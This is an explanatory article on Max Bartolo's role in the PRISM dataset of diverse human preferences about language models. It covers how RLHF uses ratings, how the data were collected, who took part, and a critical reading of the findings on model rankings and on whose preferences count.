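# Max Bartolo and the PRISM dataset of diverse human preferences about language models

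## Human feedback in 2023 and Max Bartolo's part in PRISM

PRISM is a public dataset about what people want from large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. It links survey answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, about who they are and what they want from AI, to the ratings they gave while talking to 21 models. A team led by Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford released it in April 2024. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built it and what they found, and later won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

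Max Bartolo is the eighth of the PRISM paper's twelve authors and did not lead the project. He was then at University College London (UCL) and Cohere, a company that builds language models. He had spent several years studying how people and models interact during data collection. Seven months before PRISM appeared, he co-wrote a paper arguing that human ratings are less reliable than most of the field assumed.

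### How ratings train a model

In the PRISM paper, alignment means steering an AI system's behaviour towards a set of preferences or values. Some tasks don't require asking people what they prefer, because a program can check the answer to a sum or test whether a piece of code works. Which of two poems is better, or which tone is kinder, can't be checked this way, and developers use people's preferences for such tasks, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a course lecture on preference data.

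The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show a person a prompt with two responses, and the person picks the better one. When they have collected many such choices, the developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. They adjust it until its numbers predict the choices people made. In the most common version the link between the two is

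P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a wider gap means a more lopsided vote. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. No person takes part in this last stage. That makes it cheap to run at scale, but it also means that a flaw in the ratings can spread to everything the model writes. Reward models have weaknesses of their own, too: Ye, Greenlee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, a paper Bartolo co-wrote, note that they quickly latch on to superficial features of the examples they learn from. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the choices, but they still depend on what people chose.

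Suppose that two people, Ana and Ben, each ask a model whether euthanasia is wrong. Response A takes a side, while response B sets out the arguments without taking one. On a scale up to 100, Ana gives A 90 and B 30, and Ben gives A 30 and B 90. The choice of response matters a lot to both of them, but both responses average 60 and each wins one comparison, so the formula gives the responses equal rewards. A developer who saw only the pooled data would conclude that it makes no difference which one the model produces.

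If two more people with Ana's taste join, response A wins three comparisons out of four. The gap in reward is then ln 3, or about 1.1, and training pushes the model towards A for everyone, including Ben. The gap would also be 1.1 if all four people found A slightly better and each picked it three times out of four. Once the ratings are pooled, a researcher can't tell disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person without knowing who gave which rating.

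### What the existing data lacked

Few datasets linked ratings to the people who gave them. Kirk and her co-authors listed this as one of four gaps in the feedback data available when they began. Many datasets had no identifier for the rater and little or no information about the rater's age, gender, country or beliefs.

Another gap was the heavy reliance on choices between two responses. Such a choice records which response a rater prefers, but not how strongly or why. Ana's scores of 90 and 30 would become the same single vote as scores of 61 and 60. The samples were also small or skewed, since developers recruited from technical communities or from a narrow pool of crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online). And dataset makers documented little about how they had turned values into instructions. If a company asks raters to choose the more "harmless" response but does not publish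 its guidance on what counts as harm, an outsider cannot tell whether the ratings reflect the raters' idea of harm or the company's.

Kirk and colleagues credit the DICES dataset with giving demographic details for several raters per conversation, and OpenConvos with collecting them from contributors who volunteered. Chatbot Arena and WildChat held many conversations between users and models, but the users came from a narrow community and the conversations leaned towards coding and other practical tasks. Good feedback is expensive, so some developers scraped votes from Reddit or Stack Overflow, or used language models in place of human raters. As far as Kirk and colleagues knew, nobody before PRISM had linked ratings to a detailed survey of the raters.

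They justify this by arguing that a value judgement cannot be separated from the person or community that makes it. Collecting data from a "generic" human therefore means treating somebody's particular context as universal. This argument is much more plausible for some prompts than for others, as they acknowledge. The project was announced by MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared datasets and benchmarks for machine learning. Its announcement, *Introducing PRISM*, explains that a question about the capital of France does not call for a wide range of perspectives in the way that one about the morality of abortion does. PRISM therefore aims at the second kind of question.

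### People and models in the loop

Before Bartolo worked on human feedback, he studied tasks with right and wrong answers. His doctorate at UCL, supervised by Pontus Stenetorp and Sebastian Riedel, was on how well language models perform when people try to make them fail. In *Beat the AI* (2020), by Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it and marked the answer in the text. A model immediately answered the same question, and the worker had fooled it if its answer overlapped too little with theirs. The researchers did this with three increasingly strong models and collected 36,000 questions.

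One of their results bears on any dataset made with models that will soon be out of date, including PRISM. They tested RoBERTa, the strongest of the three models, on questions it could not answer after ordinary training. After training on questions that people had written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model, it scored 39.9 on a measure of word overlap. Training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself raised the score only to 41.0, so the questions written to fool the weaker model had kept most of their usefulness.

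Dynabench turned this way of working into a public platform. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argued in *Dynabench* that models were beating the human score on newer standard tests within a few years, yet failing on simple examples outside them. They proposed a test that keeps changing. People write examples in a web browser against a current model, other people check the examples that fool it, developers train a stronger model on the results, and the next round begins. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models of that time that scored above 90% on the older tests could not pass 50% on the later rounds of examples written to fool them.

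The platform launched with four tasks, including hate speech detection, and all four relied on each example having a correct label that a second person could confirm. That assumption fails for PRISM's questions, because two people can disagree about whether a response on abortion was good without either being mistaken. But Kiela and colleagues had already written that live interaction between people and models was the essential part, and that the platform could equally be used for cooperative work with human feedback.

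PRISM used it in that way, with money from a Meta AI grant for Dynabench research. Bertie Vidgen and Adina Williams co-wrote both papers. In 2022 Bartolo edited the proceedings of a workshop on this kind of data collection with Kirk, Williams and Katerina Margatina, who all later co-wrote PRISM.

### "Human Feedback is not Gold Standard"

Bartolo's work most directly relevant to PRISM appeared in September 2023, two months before the PRISM team began collecting data. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what a single quality rating measures. They listed ten kinds of error that no response should contain, such as factual mistakes, self-contradiction, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. One group of crowdworkers rated responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, and a different group marked which errors each response contained.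 The responses were 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by four language models and the rest by people.

The authors then fitted a regression that predicts the overall rating from the errors. Six of the ten error types contributed to the prediction, and the other four rarely occurred. Refusal lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and garbling information from the request lowered them much less. A model trained on such ratings would learn that being wrong lowers its rating much less than refusing does.

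The second experiment tested whether people can judge facts when asked about them directly. The authors put hidden instructions before the prompts, telling the models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Another pair of instructions varied the complexity of the language. This gave 1,500 responses and 7,200 annotations. Because changing the tone might also change the real number of mistakes, the three authors checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and used their judgments to estimate the truth.

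Crowdworkers missed factual errors throughout, and missed more when the response sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the authors found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and asserted less. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers. Overall quality ratings rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't establish whether people prefer confident answers or perceive good answers as more confident.

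The crowdworkers were paying attention. When shown a response from a different prompt as a check, they rated it lower more than 97% of the time. The "expert" verdicts are easier to question because the experts were the authors themselves, who knew the hypothesis. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, a plain-language account of the study, acknowledges that the authors are human too but says their stake in the study made them check carefully.

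The evidence for the claim about training is weaker still. At a given level of quality, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which was tuned on preference scores without RLHF. The two models differ in many other ways, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. The comparison also favors Cohere, where Bartolo and Blunsom worked and Hosking had been an intern. All the models date from 2023 and have at most 52 billion parameters, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to later models. The finding that people mistake confidence for accuracy seems more likely to last, because it is about people.

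The study also has the limitation that PRISM was meant to remove. Hosking and colleagues recruited only native English speakers and averaged the four ratings that each response received. Their results therefore show what sways the average rater, but not whether a confident tone sways some people and puts others off.

### Bartolo's role and what he has said about it

According to the contribution statement at the end of the PRISM paper, Bartolo advised on the analysis with six others, did manual annotation with Kirk, Andrew Bean and Paul Röttger, and edited the manuscript, as all twelve authors did. The manual annotation included sorting participants' own descriptions of their ethnicity and religion into broader categories. Kirk, Scott Hale and Vidgen conceived the project, and they designed the data collection with Röttger and Margatina. Kirk and Alexander Whitefield produced the results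 and wrote the text. Kirk, Juan Ciro and Rafael Mosquera, not Bartolo, built the version of the Dynabench interface that PRISM needed.

He also had a professional interest in the subject. At Cohere he led the team in charge of Command's post-training, the stage at which developers apply human feedback. A Command model was among the 21 that PRISM participants rated, and Cohere was one of several companies that gave the project credits or research access.

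Bartolo has made few public comments on PRISM. For the announcement he told MLCommons, where he co-chaired a working group on data, that "Human preference is intricate and multifaceted, but current methods simplify this complexity." Vidgen put it more pointedly there, saying that one should ask whom a model has been aligned to. In November 2024 Bartolo gave a seminar at Cambridge, and the abstract of Bartolo (2024), *10 Slides on Human Feedback*, discusses how, where and from whom developers should collect feedback, the same questions that open the PRISM paper. In March 2025, while still at Cohere, he gave an interview of nearly an hour and a half to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The contents list in Metacast's *Reasoning, Robustness, and Human Feedback in AI* (2025) runs from the limits of human feedback, citing the 2023 paper, to cultural and demographic influences on how models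 behave, citing PRISM.

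## How the data were collected in late 2023, and what people talked about

PRISM's participants were workers on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in online studies. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, they filled in a survey and then talked to language models. Kirk and colleagues paid them £9 an hour, and the two stages took 70 minutes on average. Participants had to be adults who were fluent in English, but they didn't need to know anything about AI. About one in ten were unfamiliar with language models, so everyone read a short explanation of them first.

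The team asked participants not to use a language model to write their answers, and warned that anyone who did would not be paid. The software did not prevent this. One author later read 100 randomly chosen texts and judged that people had written all of them.

### From one participant to a set of records

Suppose Ana, who liked the response that took a side on euthanasia, is a 34-year-old nurse living in Chile. In the survey she gives her age, gender, education, work, marital status, level of English, and countries of birth and residence. She describes her ethnicity and religion in her own words, because no single list would suit every country. She writes a few sentences about her values, and a few more telling an imaginary AI how to behave. She also moves sliders to show how important she finds eight qualities in a model, such as being factual or reflecting her values, and the software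 stores each position as a number from 0 to 100 that she never sees. Her answers become one row in the survey file, with a new ID in place of her Prolific ID.

In the second stage, Ana is asked to have six conversations, two of each type. In an unguided conversation, she can talk about anything. In a values-guided one, she should raise something that is important to her or represents her values. In a controversy-guided one, she should raise something people in her community, culture or country disagree about. She chooses the controversy-guided type and enters "Is euthanasia wrong?" The interface, which ran on Dynabench, sends her prompt to four of the 21 models at random. It drops any model that takes longer than 30 seconds, so some people see fewer than four responses. Ana rates each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without knowing which model wrote it. The software records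 her ratings as 90, 55, 30 and 12 on a scale of 1 to 100 that she cannot see.

The rest of the conversation uses only the model that scored 90. Ana must send at least one more message, and she gets two responses from that model, which differ because the model's words are chosen partly at random. She scores them 88 and 80 and ends the conversation there, though the average conversation lasted 3.4 turns. She then rates the winning opening response on seven of the survey's eight qualities, and rates how much each of the seven mattered to her choice. Finally, she writes a comment on the whole conversation, including what an ideal one would have looked like.

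This conversation has one row in the conversations file and six in a third file, where each row holds a prompt, one response, the model's name and the score. Ana's ID appears in all three files, so a researcher can check whether Ana, who gave 90 to the response that took a side, also wanted models to reflect her values. Her four opening scores give six comparisons between pairs of models, each showing which model scored higher and by how much.

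Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses. Only 30,049 of the responses come from opening turns. In later turns, a single model wrote both responses, so more than half of the ratings are of little use for comparing models.

### What the design choices cost

The team preferred sliders to rankings because a researcher can turn ratings into a ranking, but can't recover ratings from one. But people may use a slider differently. If Ana's scores run from 60 to 95 and Ben's from 5 to 40, the scores alone don't show whether Ben is a harsher marker or the models work less well for him. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same average would correct for harsh marking, but also hide any real difference in how well the models work for different people. Kirk and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to have people rank the responses, or to collect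 both ratings and rankings.

Slider scores are also imprecise. In 44 cases a participant received identical responses to the same prompt, usually from two versions of one model. The scores for these duplicates differed by 5.8 points on average, though the median gap was 1. The authors recommend treating two responses as tied when their scores are within 5 to 10 points of each other.

The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted participants' own judgement. This makes it hard to know what a score measures. It could reflect a participant's views on euthanasia, their taste in prose, or the response's confident tone, which Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had found to go with higher ratings. The top-rated model also stayed for the rest of the conversation, so Kirk and her co-authors say they can't rule out that some people favoured an offensive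 or controversial model because it was more interesting to talk to.

Participants could choose their own topics, which made the conversations more like ordinary use but meant that few people rated the same thing. Only about one opening prompt in eight closely matched another participant's. Two people may therefore score a model differently because they asked it different questions.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 634 of the dataset's 106,554 texts, or 0.6%, as potentially harmful. The paper's main text gives the rate as 0.06%, which is too low by a factor of ten. The tool flagged 1.7% of participants' prompts and 0.2% of models' responses, and it may have missed some cases. The team released everything unfiltered so other researchers could study how models handle such prompts and how people react.

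The team told every model to keep its responses to about 50 words, so that differences in length would not drive the ratings and participants would not tire. Responses still varied in length and averaged 89 words, and a hard limit on output cut some of them off abruptly. The dataset also lacks the fuller answers that a chatbot might normally give on a subject like euthanasia.

The choice of 21 models, made in October 2023, also limited what the data could show. Twelve were commercial models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, OpenAI and the European company Aleph Alpha. The other nine were open models that anyone could download, chosen from the top of a public leaderboard. The 21 ranged from GPT-4 to small models with 7 billion parameters, and the average participant rated 14 of them. The team's instructions to the models didn't mention ethics or helpfulness, but developers had already trained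 many of them to behave in particular ways. If Ana wanted a response that none of the models would give, she could say so only in her comment, not through her scores.

### Who took part

Of the 1,500 people who completed the survey, 1,396 went on to talk to the models. Some did not hold two conversations of each type, so the release also marks a balanced subset of 1,246 people and about 6,700 conversations.

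Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through 33 studies on Prolific, including the census-representative samples for the UK and the US. (The paper's main text gives 33 for the rest of the world alone, but its list of studies includes these two.) The two samples had 300 places each but ended with 341 people in the UK and 386 in the US, because two cyberattacks interrupted the work, Prolific refilled places that had timed out, and the original participants then came back and finished. Together the two samples make up nearly half of the dataset.

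The UK and US samples, described as "census-representative", match the census only roughly. Prolific matches age, gender and ethnicity separately, so a sample can have the right number of women and of people over 65 but too few women over 65. The authors checked combinations of the three against census data and found too many White and middle-aged people in the US sample. They then cut the samples to 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US. This brought both closer to the census, but the UK sample had too few older people and the US sample still had too many White people. They did not control for income, education or politics.

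The other 31 studies covered 30 countries and one pooled group for Asia. The team spread places across regions and capped each country outside the UK and US at 100 participants, because Europeans would otherwise have dominated the sample. But it could recruit only where Prolific had English-speaking workers. All the eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa, and the team found only 18 people for the Asian study.

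The sample was less broad than its 75 countries of birth suggest. Participants lived in 38 countries, and 23 of the birth countries had only one participant each. Of the world's seven most populous countries, only the US had any residents in the sample. Nobody reported living in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil. The regional groups are also narrow. The Middle East group has 50 people, 94% of them born in Israel, so its results mostly reflect the preferences of Israelis.

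About 65% of participants were White, 59% had a university degree and half were not religious. There were 31 Muslims and five Hindus. All the participants were people who do paid tasks online, so they are probably more comfortable with computers than other people where they live. About 99% of the text is in English.

In one early study by Anthropic researchers, 28 people, all living in the US, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. PRISM is a large improvement on that, though it is not a representative sample of the world's population.

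### What participants wanted from a model

In the survey, participants rated how strongly they agreed that each of eight qualities was important. Kirk and colleagues report these averages and standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread):

| It is important that a model... | Mean (0–100) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| is helpful and relevant | 89 | 14 |
| is factual and informative | 89 | 16 |
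| writes well | 87 | 16 |
| is safe | 80 | 25 |
| summarises several viewpoints | 76 | 20 |
| is creative | 70 | 22 |
| adapts to the user | 68 | 25 |
| reflects the user's values or culture | 54 | 26 |

Nearly everyone wanted a helpful and factual model. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect the user's own values, which is awkward because researchers often describe their aim as aligning models with human values. The answers followed a wide bell shape around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two camps.

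A low score on that last question is also hard to interpret. It may come from someone who doesn't care about values, or from someone who cares a great deal and wants the model to stay neutral. Many of the 332 people who added qualities of their own asked for a model without political or cultural bias, which suggests that some low scores came from people who wanted neutrality. One person wanted sensitivity to indigenous views, and another wanted the model to reflect Western cultural norms.

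People's survey answers were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. They may have misjudged what would influence them, but the weak relationship does not prove that their survey answers were wrong, because someone who values safety and then asks for recipes has little reason to cite safety when choosing a response. Later studies also examined this mismatch.

### What people talked about

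In the first of the paper's three case studies, Kirk and colleagues examined whether different people start different conversations. They used only the opening prompts, because later messages depend on the model's replies. They used a language model to convert each of the 8,011 prompts into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then used an algorithm to identify dense groups of at least 80 prompts, which produced 22 topics covering about 70% of the prompts and left the rest unassigned.

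The largest topics were personal relationships and popular culture, followed by job search (448 prompts), religion (441) and elections (401). Some topics reflected the date, including Israel and Palestine (320 prompts, written weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023) and a smaller group about planning Christmas and other holidays.

To separate the influences on topic, the authors fitted the same regression for each of the 22:

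topic = baseline + gender + age + birth region + ethnicity + religion + conversation type + error

The outcome variable is 1 if a prompt belongs to the topic and 0 if it doesn't. Each coefficient estimates how much more or less likely a group is to raise the topic than a reference group, with the other factors held fixed. The reference group is men for gender and people born in the US for region.

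The type of conversation strongly affected what people talked about. When guided towards controversy, they tended to discuss abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. When guided towards values, they tended to discuss relationships, work and religion, and when given no guidance, popular culture, recipes and travel. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to conversation type. These differences are fairly solid evidence that the instructions worked, because most participants held conversations of all three types, so the comparison is largely between the same people. The mix of topics in PRISM therefore partly reflects the researchers' instructions and doesn't show what people ask chatbots about on their own.

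Identity mattered less, though 73 of the 638 coefficients for gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion (11%) were significant at the 99% level, and chance alone would produce about six. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and people over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25. Black participants discussed climate change less than White participants did, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. On average, though, the regressions explained only 3% of the variation in whether a prompt fell under a topic, even with conversation type included. Such figures tend to be low for rare events, but demographics would still be a poor way to predict what someone will ask.

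Some of the differences also have more than one possible explanation. Participants from the Middle East were especially likely to discuss Israel and Palestine, but nearly all of them were born in Israel and 57% gave their religion as Jewish, so the regression can't separate the effects of region, nationality and religion.

### The same question, different scores

Even if people from different groups mostly raise the same subjects, they might disagree about the responses. To check this, Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who typed almost the same prompt. Fourteen prompts asked "Does God exist?", half from religious and half from non-religious participants, with every region represented. Three of these participants got the same one-word reply, "yes", from Flan-T5, an older Google model. One scored it 71, and the other two each scored it 17.

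In 40 cases, at least two people rated exactly the same response to the same prompt. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35 points, compared with about 6 when the same person rated duplicates. The researchers conclude that people's preferences differ even when the conversation is the same.

The numbers better support a weaker claim. Those duplicates nearly always appeared side by side on one screen, which made it easy to give them matching scores, so 6 points probably understates how much a person's scores would vary from day to day. Many of the 40 cases are greetings, and only three concern religion. Eight people who typed "hello" got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. They were very unlikely to be disagreeing about values. Some may have scored more harshly or expected more from a greeting.

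A researcher can remove much of this problem by comparing only scores that the same person gave on the same screen, since someone who scores harshly does so for all four responses. Kirk and her co-authors did this when they later ranked the models.

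## The 2024 findings on whose preferences count, and the NeurIPS award

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using only the opening turns, in which one person scored up to four models side by side. They treated each pair of scores on a screen as a battle, won by the model with the higher score. If the scores were within 5 points, they called it a tie and gave each model a win. None of Ana's six comparisons was a tie. They used the balanced subset so that a group's ranking wouldn't depend on which type of conversation its members held most often. This gave 35,320 battles, or about 168 for each pair of models.

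### From battles to a ranking

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* ranks the models using a method that Negahban, Oh and Shah introduced in *Rank Centrality* (2012). It doesn't rank them by average score, because that assumes all participants use the slider in the same way, or by Elo ratings, the system used in chess, because those depend on the order of the comparisons between models.

Imagine a walker who is always standing on one of the models. At each step, the walker picks one of the other models at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of battles it won against the current one. Otherwise the walker stays put. With n models,

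P(move from i to j) = (share of battles that j won against i) / (n − 1)

After many steps, the share of time the walker has spent on each model settles to a fixed number, which is the model's score. A model scores well by beating many others, or by beating others that score well.

Suppose there are three models. A beats B in 60% of their battles, A beats C in 70%, and B beats C in 60%. From A, the walker moves to B with probability 0.4/2 = 0.20 and to C with probability 0.3/2 = 0.15. In the long run the walker must leave each model as often as they arrive, so the scores a, b and c satisfy

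0.35a = 0.30b + 0.35c
0.50b = 0.20a + 0.30c
a + b + c = 1

The solution is about 0.48 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.21 for C. If B beats A 60% of the time instead, and nothing else changes, the scores become 0.36, 0.43 and 0.21, and B leads. (Kirk and colleagues also credited models with a win before counting began, to steady the results. The example leaves this out.)

Chance can easily cause a reversal like this when there are few battles. A sample of 100 PRISM participants gives about 14 battles for each pair of models. A model that would win 60% of its battles against a rival in the long run has about a 15% chance of losing most of those 14. With 50 participants, each pair has about 7 battles, and the chance rises to 29%.

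The researchers drew 100 people at random, ranked the models using only their conversations, and repeated this 1,000 times. The order changed a lot from one draw to the next, especially in the middle of the ranking. The top ten models had fairly similar scores, so a small change in who took part could move a model several places. With samples of only ten people, almost any model could come out near the top. The researchers cited a rule that a stable ranking of n models needs on the order of n log n battles, or about 64 for 21 models. Ten people supply about 283 battles, so meeting the rule does little to guarantee a stable ranking when models are this close.

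The choice of ranking method mattered less. Other methods ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 1.0, though models in the middle again changed places.

### How much do topic and region matter?

Cohere's Command did well in all three types of conversation, and Flan-T5 did badly in all of them. Other models' rankings varied with the subject. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in controversy-guided conversations and much lower in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. These shifts rest on a reasonable amount of data, since each type of conversation has about 56 battles per pair of models, nearly as many as a random sample of 500 people would supply.

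The regional shifts have much less data behind them. The authors ranked the models separately for each region of birth with at least 20 people, and gave three examples of models whose rank changed. The table lists these examples with the number of participants born in each region and the number of battles per pair of models they would supply at the average rate. Both numbers are upper limits, because they count all 1,500 participants and the rankings used only the balanced subset.

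| Shift from the overall ranking | Region of birth | Participants | Battles per pair, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 falls 4 places | US | 338 | about 46 |
| Mistral-7B rises 7 places | Africa | 118 | about 16 |
| Llama-7B falls 7 places | Asia | 60 | about 8 |

The two larger shifts come from the two smaller groups, as one would expect if the shifts were mostly noise. Random samples of 100 people give unstable rankings, and the Asian group is smaller than that. With nine regions and 21 models, there were also 189 changes in rank to choose examples from. Each regional ranking was calculated once, without resampling, so the shifts come without margins of error. A fair test would be to draw 60 people at random from the whole dataset many times and count how often some model moves by seven places.

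PRISM has too few participants from most regions to show whether people in different regions want the same thing from a model. Kirk and colleagues summarized the exercise as revealing "substantial noise" in the ranks, depending on who took part.

Later projects have recruited far more people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, which recruited 23,404 people on Prolific, sampled by age, ethnicity and politics, to rate 28 models. They all came from the UK or the US, so HUMAINE can't show what people in Africa or Asia prefer. Even at this scale, smaller groups can have few votes for each comparison. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses HUMAINE votes on 15 models, and the smallest ethnic group in that analysis has 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models. The same paper reports substantial differences between groups in votes from LMArena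 (formerly Chatbot Arena).

### Why GPT-4 ranked so low

Participants rated OpenAI's GPT-4 below smaller models like Zephyr-7B, which Rafael Mosquera, an engineer at MLCommons and one of PRISM's authors, called very surprising. To compare PRISM with Chatbot Arena, the authors took the 14 models that appeared in both and repeatedly drew 80 battles per pair of models from each source. The GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and Zephyr-7B did significantly better.

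Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences in topics and raters explain much of this. Many people on Chatbot Arena may already have had a favourite model, while some PRISM participants had never used a language model.

The authors also looked for differences in style. They read battles between Command and two versions of GPT-4, noted features that seemed to matter, and then fitted a regression to the scores of all the opening responses:

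| Feature of the response | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| 100 extra characters | +2.7 |
| A numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| A question at the end | +2.6 |
| Line breaks | −10.8 |
| A refusal | −9.0 |
| Naming the model or its maker | −3.6 |
| A disclaimer such as "As an AI, I don't have opinions" | −2.3 |

Command wrote longer responses than other models, used more lists and more often ended with a question. Longer responses tended to score higher, which is a problem for the ranking because a model that obeyed the 50-word limit would have tended to score lower than one that didn't.

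The figure for lists excludes the effect of line breaks, which nearly all lists contain. Together, the two effects lower the score by 3.6 points. A list would need about 130 more characters than a single block of text to make up the difference.

The penalty for refusals agrees with what Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had found a few months earlier. Kirk and colleagues also report that when at least one model refused, participants chose a response that was not a refusal 73% of the time. This is weak evidence, because if one response in four is a refusal, someone choosing at random will avoid it 75% of the time. The regression is better evidence, though it doesn't hold the model, the person or the prompt fixed. Refusals may score badly partly because they come up on subjects where every response tends to score badly.

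Together, these features explain only 6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.06). They may matter more to the ranking than that figure suggests, because much of the other variation could come from some people scoring more harshly than others, which affects the scores but not which model wins a battle. Still, the regression doesn't establish that GPT-4 lost because of its style, and the content of the responses could also have mattered a lot.

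### Letting one group choose for everyone

In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues examined what happens to people when others choose the model for them. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback. As a cheaper substitute, they had samples of participants select their favourite from the 21 existing models, then measured how well that model suited other people, which they call the model's welfare.

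The main analysis compared seven ways of deciding who chooses the language model. Four were random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US census-representative sample. The other three were samples of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people over 45. The analysis then measured how each choice affected the whole US sample and three groups within it, which were people who were not male, people who were not white, and people under 45.

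The PRISM researchers measured welfare by a population's average rating of the chosen model and by how often people picked that model when it was among their options. The second measure doesn't depend on how people use the rating slider. They drew each kind of sample many times to get a spread of outcomes. They counted one way of sampling as better than another only if its outcomes were no more likely to fall below any given level of welfare.

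Larger samples did better than smaller ones, since a small sample is more likely to pick a poor model by chance. Samples of 100 men left both the rest of the population and the US sample as a whole worse off than representative samples of 100 did.

One hundred white raters served the US sample as a whole better than 100 representative raters did, but they left non-white people worse off.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 70% of a population is white. White people give model X an average of 70 and model Y an average of 60, while everyone else gives X 50 and Y 66. The overall average is 64 for X and 61.8 for Y. A sample of white raters will almost always favor X, because their averages differ by 10 points. In a representative sample the expected gap is only 2.2 points, so the sample will sometimes favor Y by chance. Using only white raters therefore leads to a higher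 overall average, but the other 30% usually end up with a model they rate 16 points lower. Kirk and colleagues draw the same lesson, that a population's average can conceal harm to a minority. This argument about averages is sound even if the effect in their own data turns out to be small.

It is less clear that the data show a real difference in taste between the groups, because the experiment used the same ratings to choose the model and to measure the welfare it produced. Suppose men and women had identical tastes and their ratings differed only by chance. If women happened to give one model high scores, a mixed sample would be more likely to choose it than a sample of men would, and those same scores would make it look good for women. The experiment would then show that women lose out when only men choose, even though their tastes were the same. Choosing the model with half of the people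 and measuring welfare with the other half would avoid this problem.

The authors got similar results for the UK, and again when they filled in the missing ratings with estimates, but neither check addresses the reuse of ratings. They do warn that small groups could produce differences by chance. They also say they can't tell whether groups judge the same conversations differently or simply have different conversations.

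### Does 45% mean that most people prefer something else?

Even the model that did best on the second measure in the US was picked only 45% of the time when it was an option. Kirk and colleagues infer that no model will be most people's first choice.

But participants usually had four responses to choose from, so a model no better than the others would win about 25% of the time, and 45% is nearly twice that. A figure of 45% is also compatible with complete agreement between people. If everyone had the same taste, and the best model wrote the best of the four responses to 45% of prompts, everyone would pick it 45% of the time and still agree that it was the best model overall.

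Noisy ratings lower the figure further. If two responses seem about equally good to Ana, a slight movement of the slider determines which one counts as her choice. Participants also rated each model they encountered only about one and a half times on average, which is too few to establish that anyone has a settled favourite.

As the paper says, the figure would be even lower if people chose among all 21 models. The figure also rules out the idea that one model gave nearly everyone the response they liked best. But it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from differences between people, which the argument for pluralism depends on.

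### What the authors concluded about pluralism

Kirk and colleagues argue that developers have to decide whom a model should be aligned to, which could be a single user, a group, a country or everyone. If two users disagree about euthanasia, for example, a developer building one model for both could personalise it or look for a response that both would accept. Kirk and colleagues think PRISM can support either approach and see the two as compatible. They add that people might reach different conclusions if they discussed the question in a group, which PRISM participants never did.

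Bartolo and his co-authors don't think models should do whatever people prefer. People's preferences can be bad for them. Many participants wanted a chatty model that sounded human, and asked it about its favourite colour or whether it believed in God, although other researchers have warned about the harms of treating AI systems as people. Preferences can also conflict with other people's interests. For example, if one person gets a model that takes sides in heated debates, that affects other people too.

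Asking more people does not always help either. The PRISM paper notes that a representative sample of Victorian Britain would have endorsed rules about race and sexuality that many British people would now find unacceptable. Nearly all of PRISM's Middle Eastern participants were born in Israel, so a model that followed the participants' majority view on the Israel–Palestine conflict would reflect that imbalance. At the other extreme, one could argue that some questions should never be put to a crowd. The paper seeks a middle way, in which continuing discussion within communities sets the limits, but it concedes that in practice the companies that build the models probably have the most power to set them.

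They also acknowledge that participation in PRISM amounted to little. Many participants wrote that they had enjoyed the task or learned from it, but they got no power to change any deployed model and no guarantee of a share in the profits from better ones.

### A more cautious abstract, and an award

The first version of the paper appeared in April 2024 as *The PRISM Alignment Project*. In the abstract, Kirk and colleagues claimed that the case studies showed "it matters which humans set alignment norms", and they ended with a call for broader participation in AI development. For the version published in the NeurIPS proceedings that December, they changed "Project" to "Dataset" in the title and removed the call from the abstract. They now wrote that the case studies demonstrate "the need for careful consideration of which humans provide alignment data".

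The later wording fits the evidence better. The case studies show that a different set of people can produce a different ranking or choose a different model, which is a good reason to be careful about whom one asks. They are much weaker evidence that particular regions or demographic groups want different models, because chance could explain a good part of the differences.

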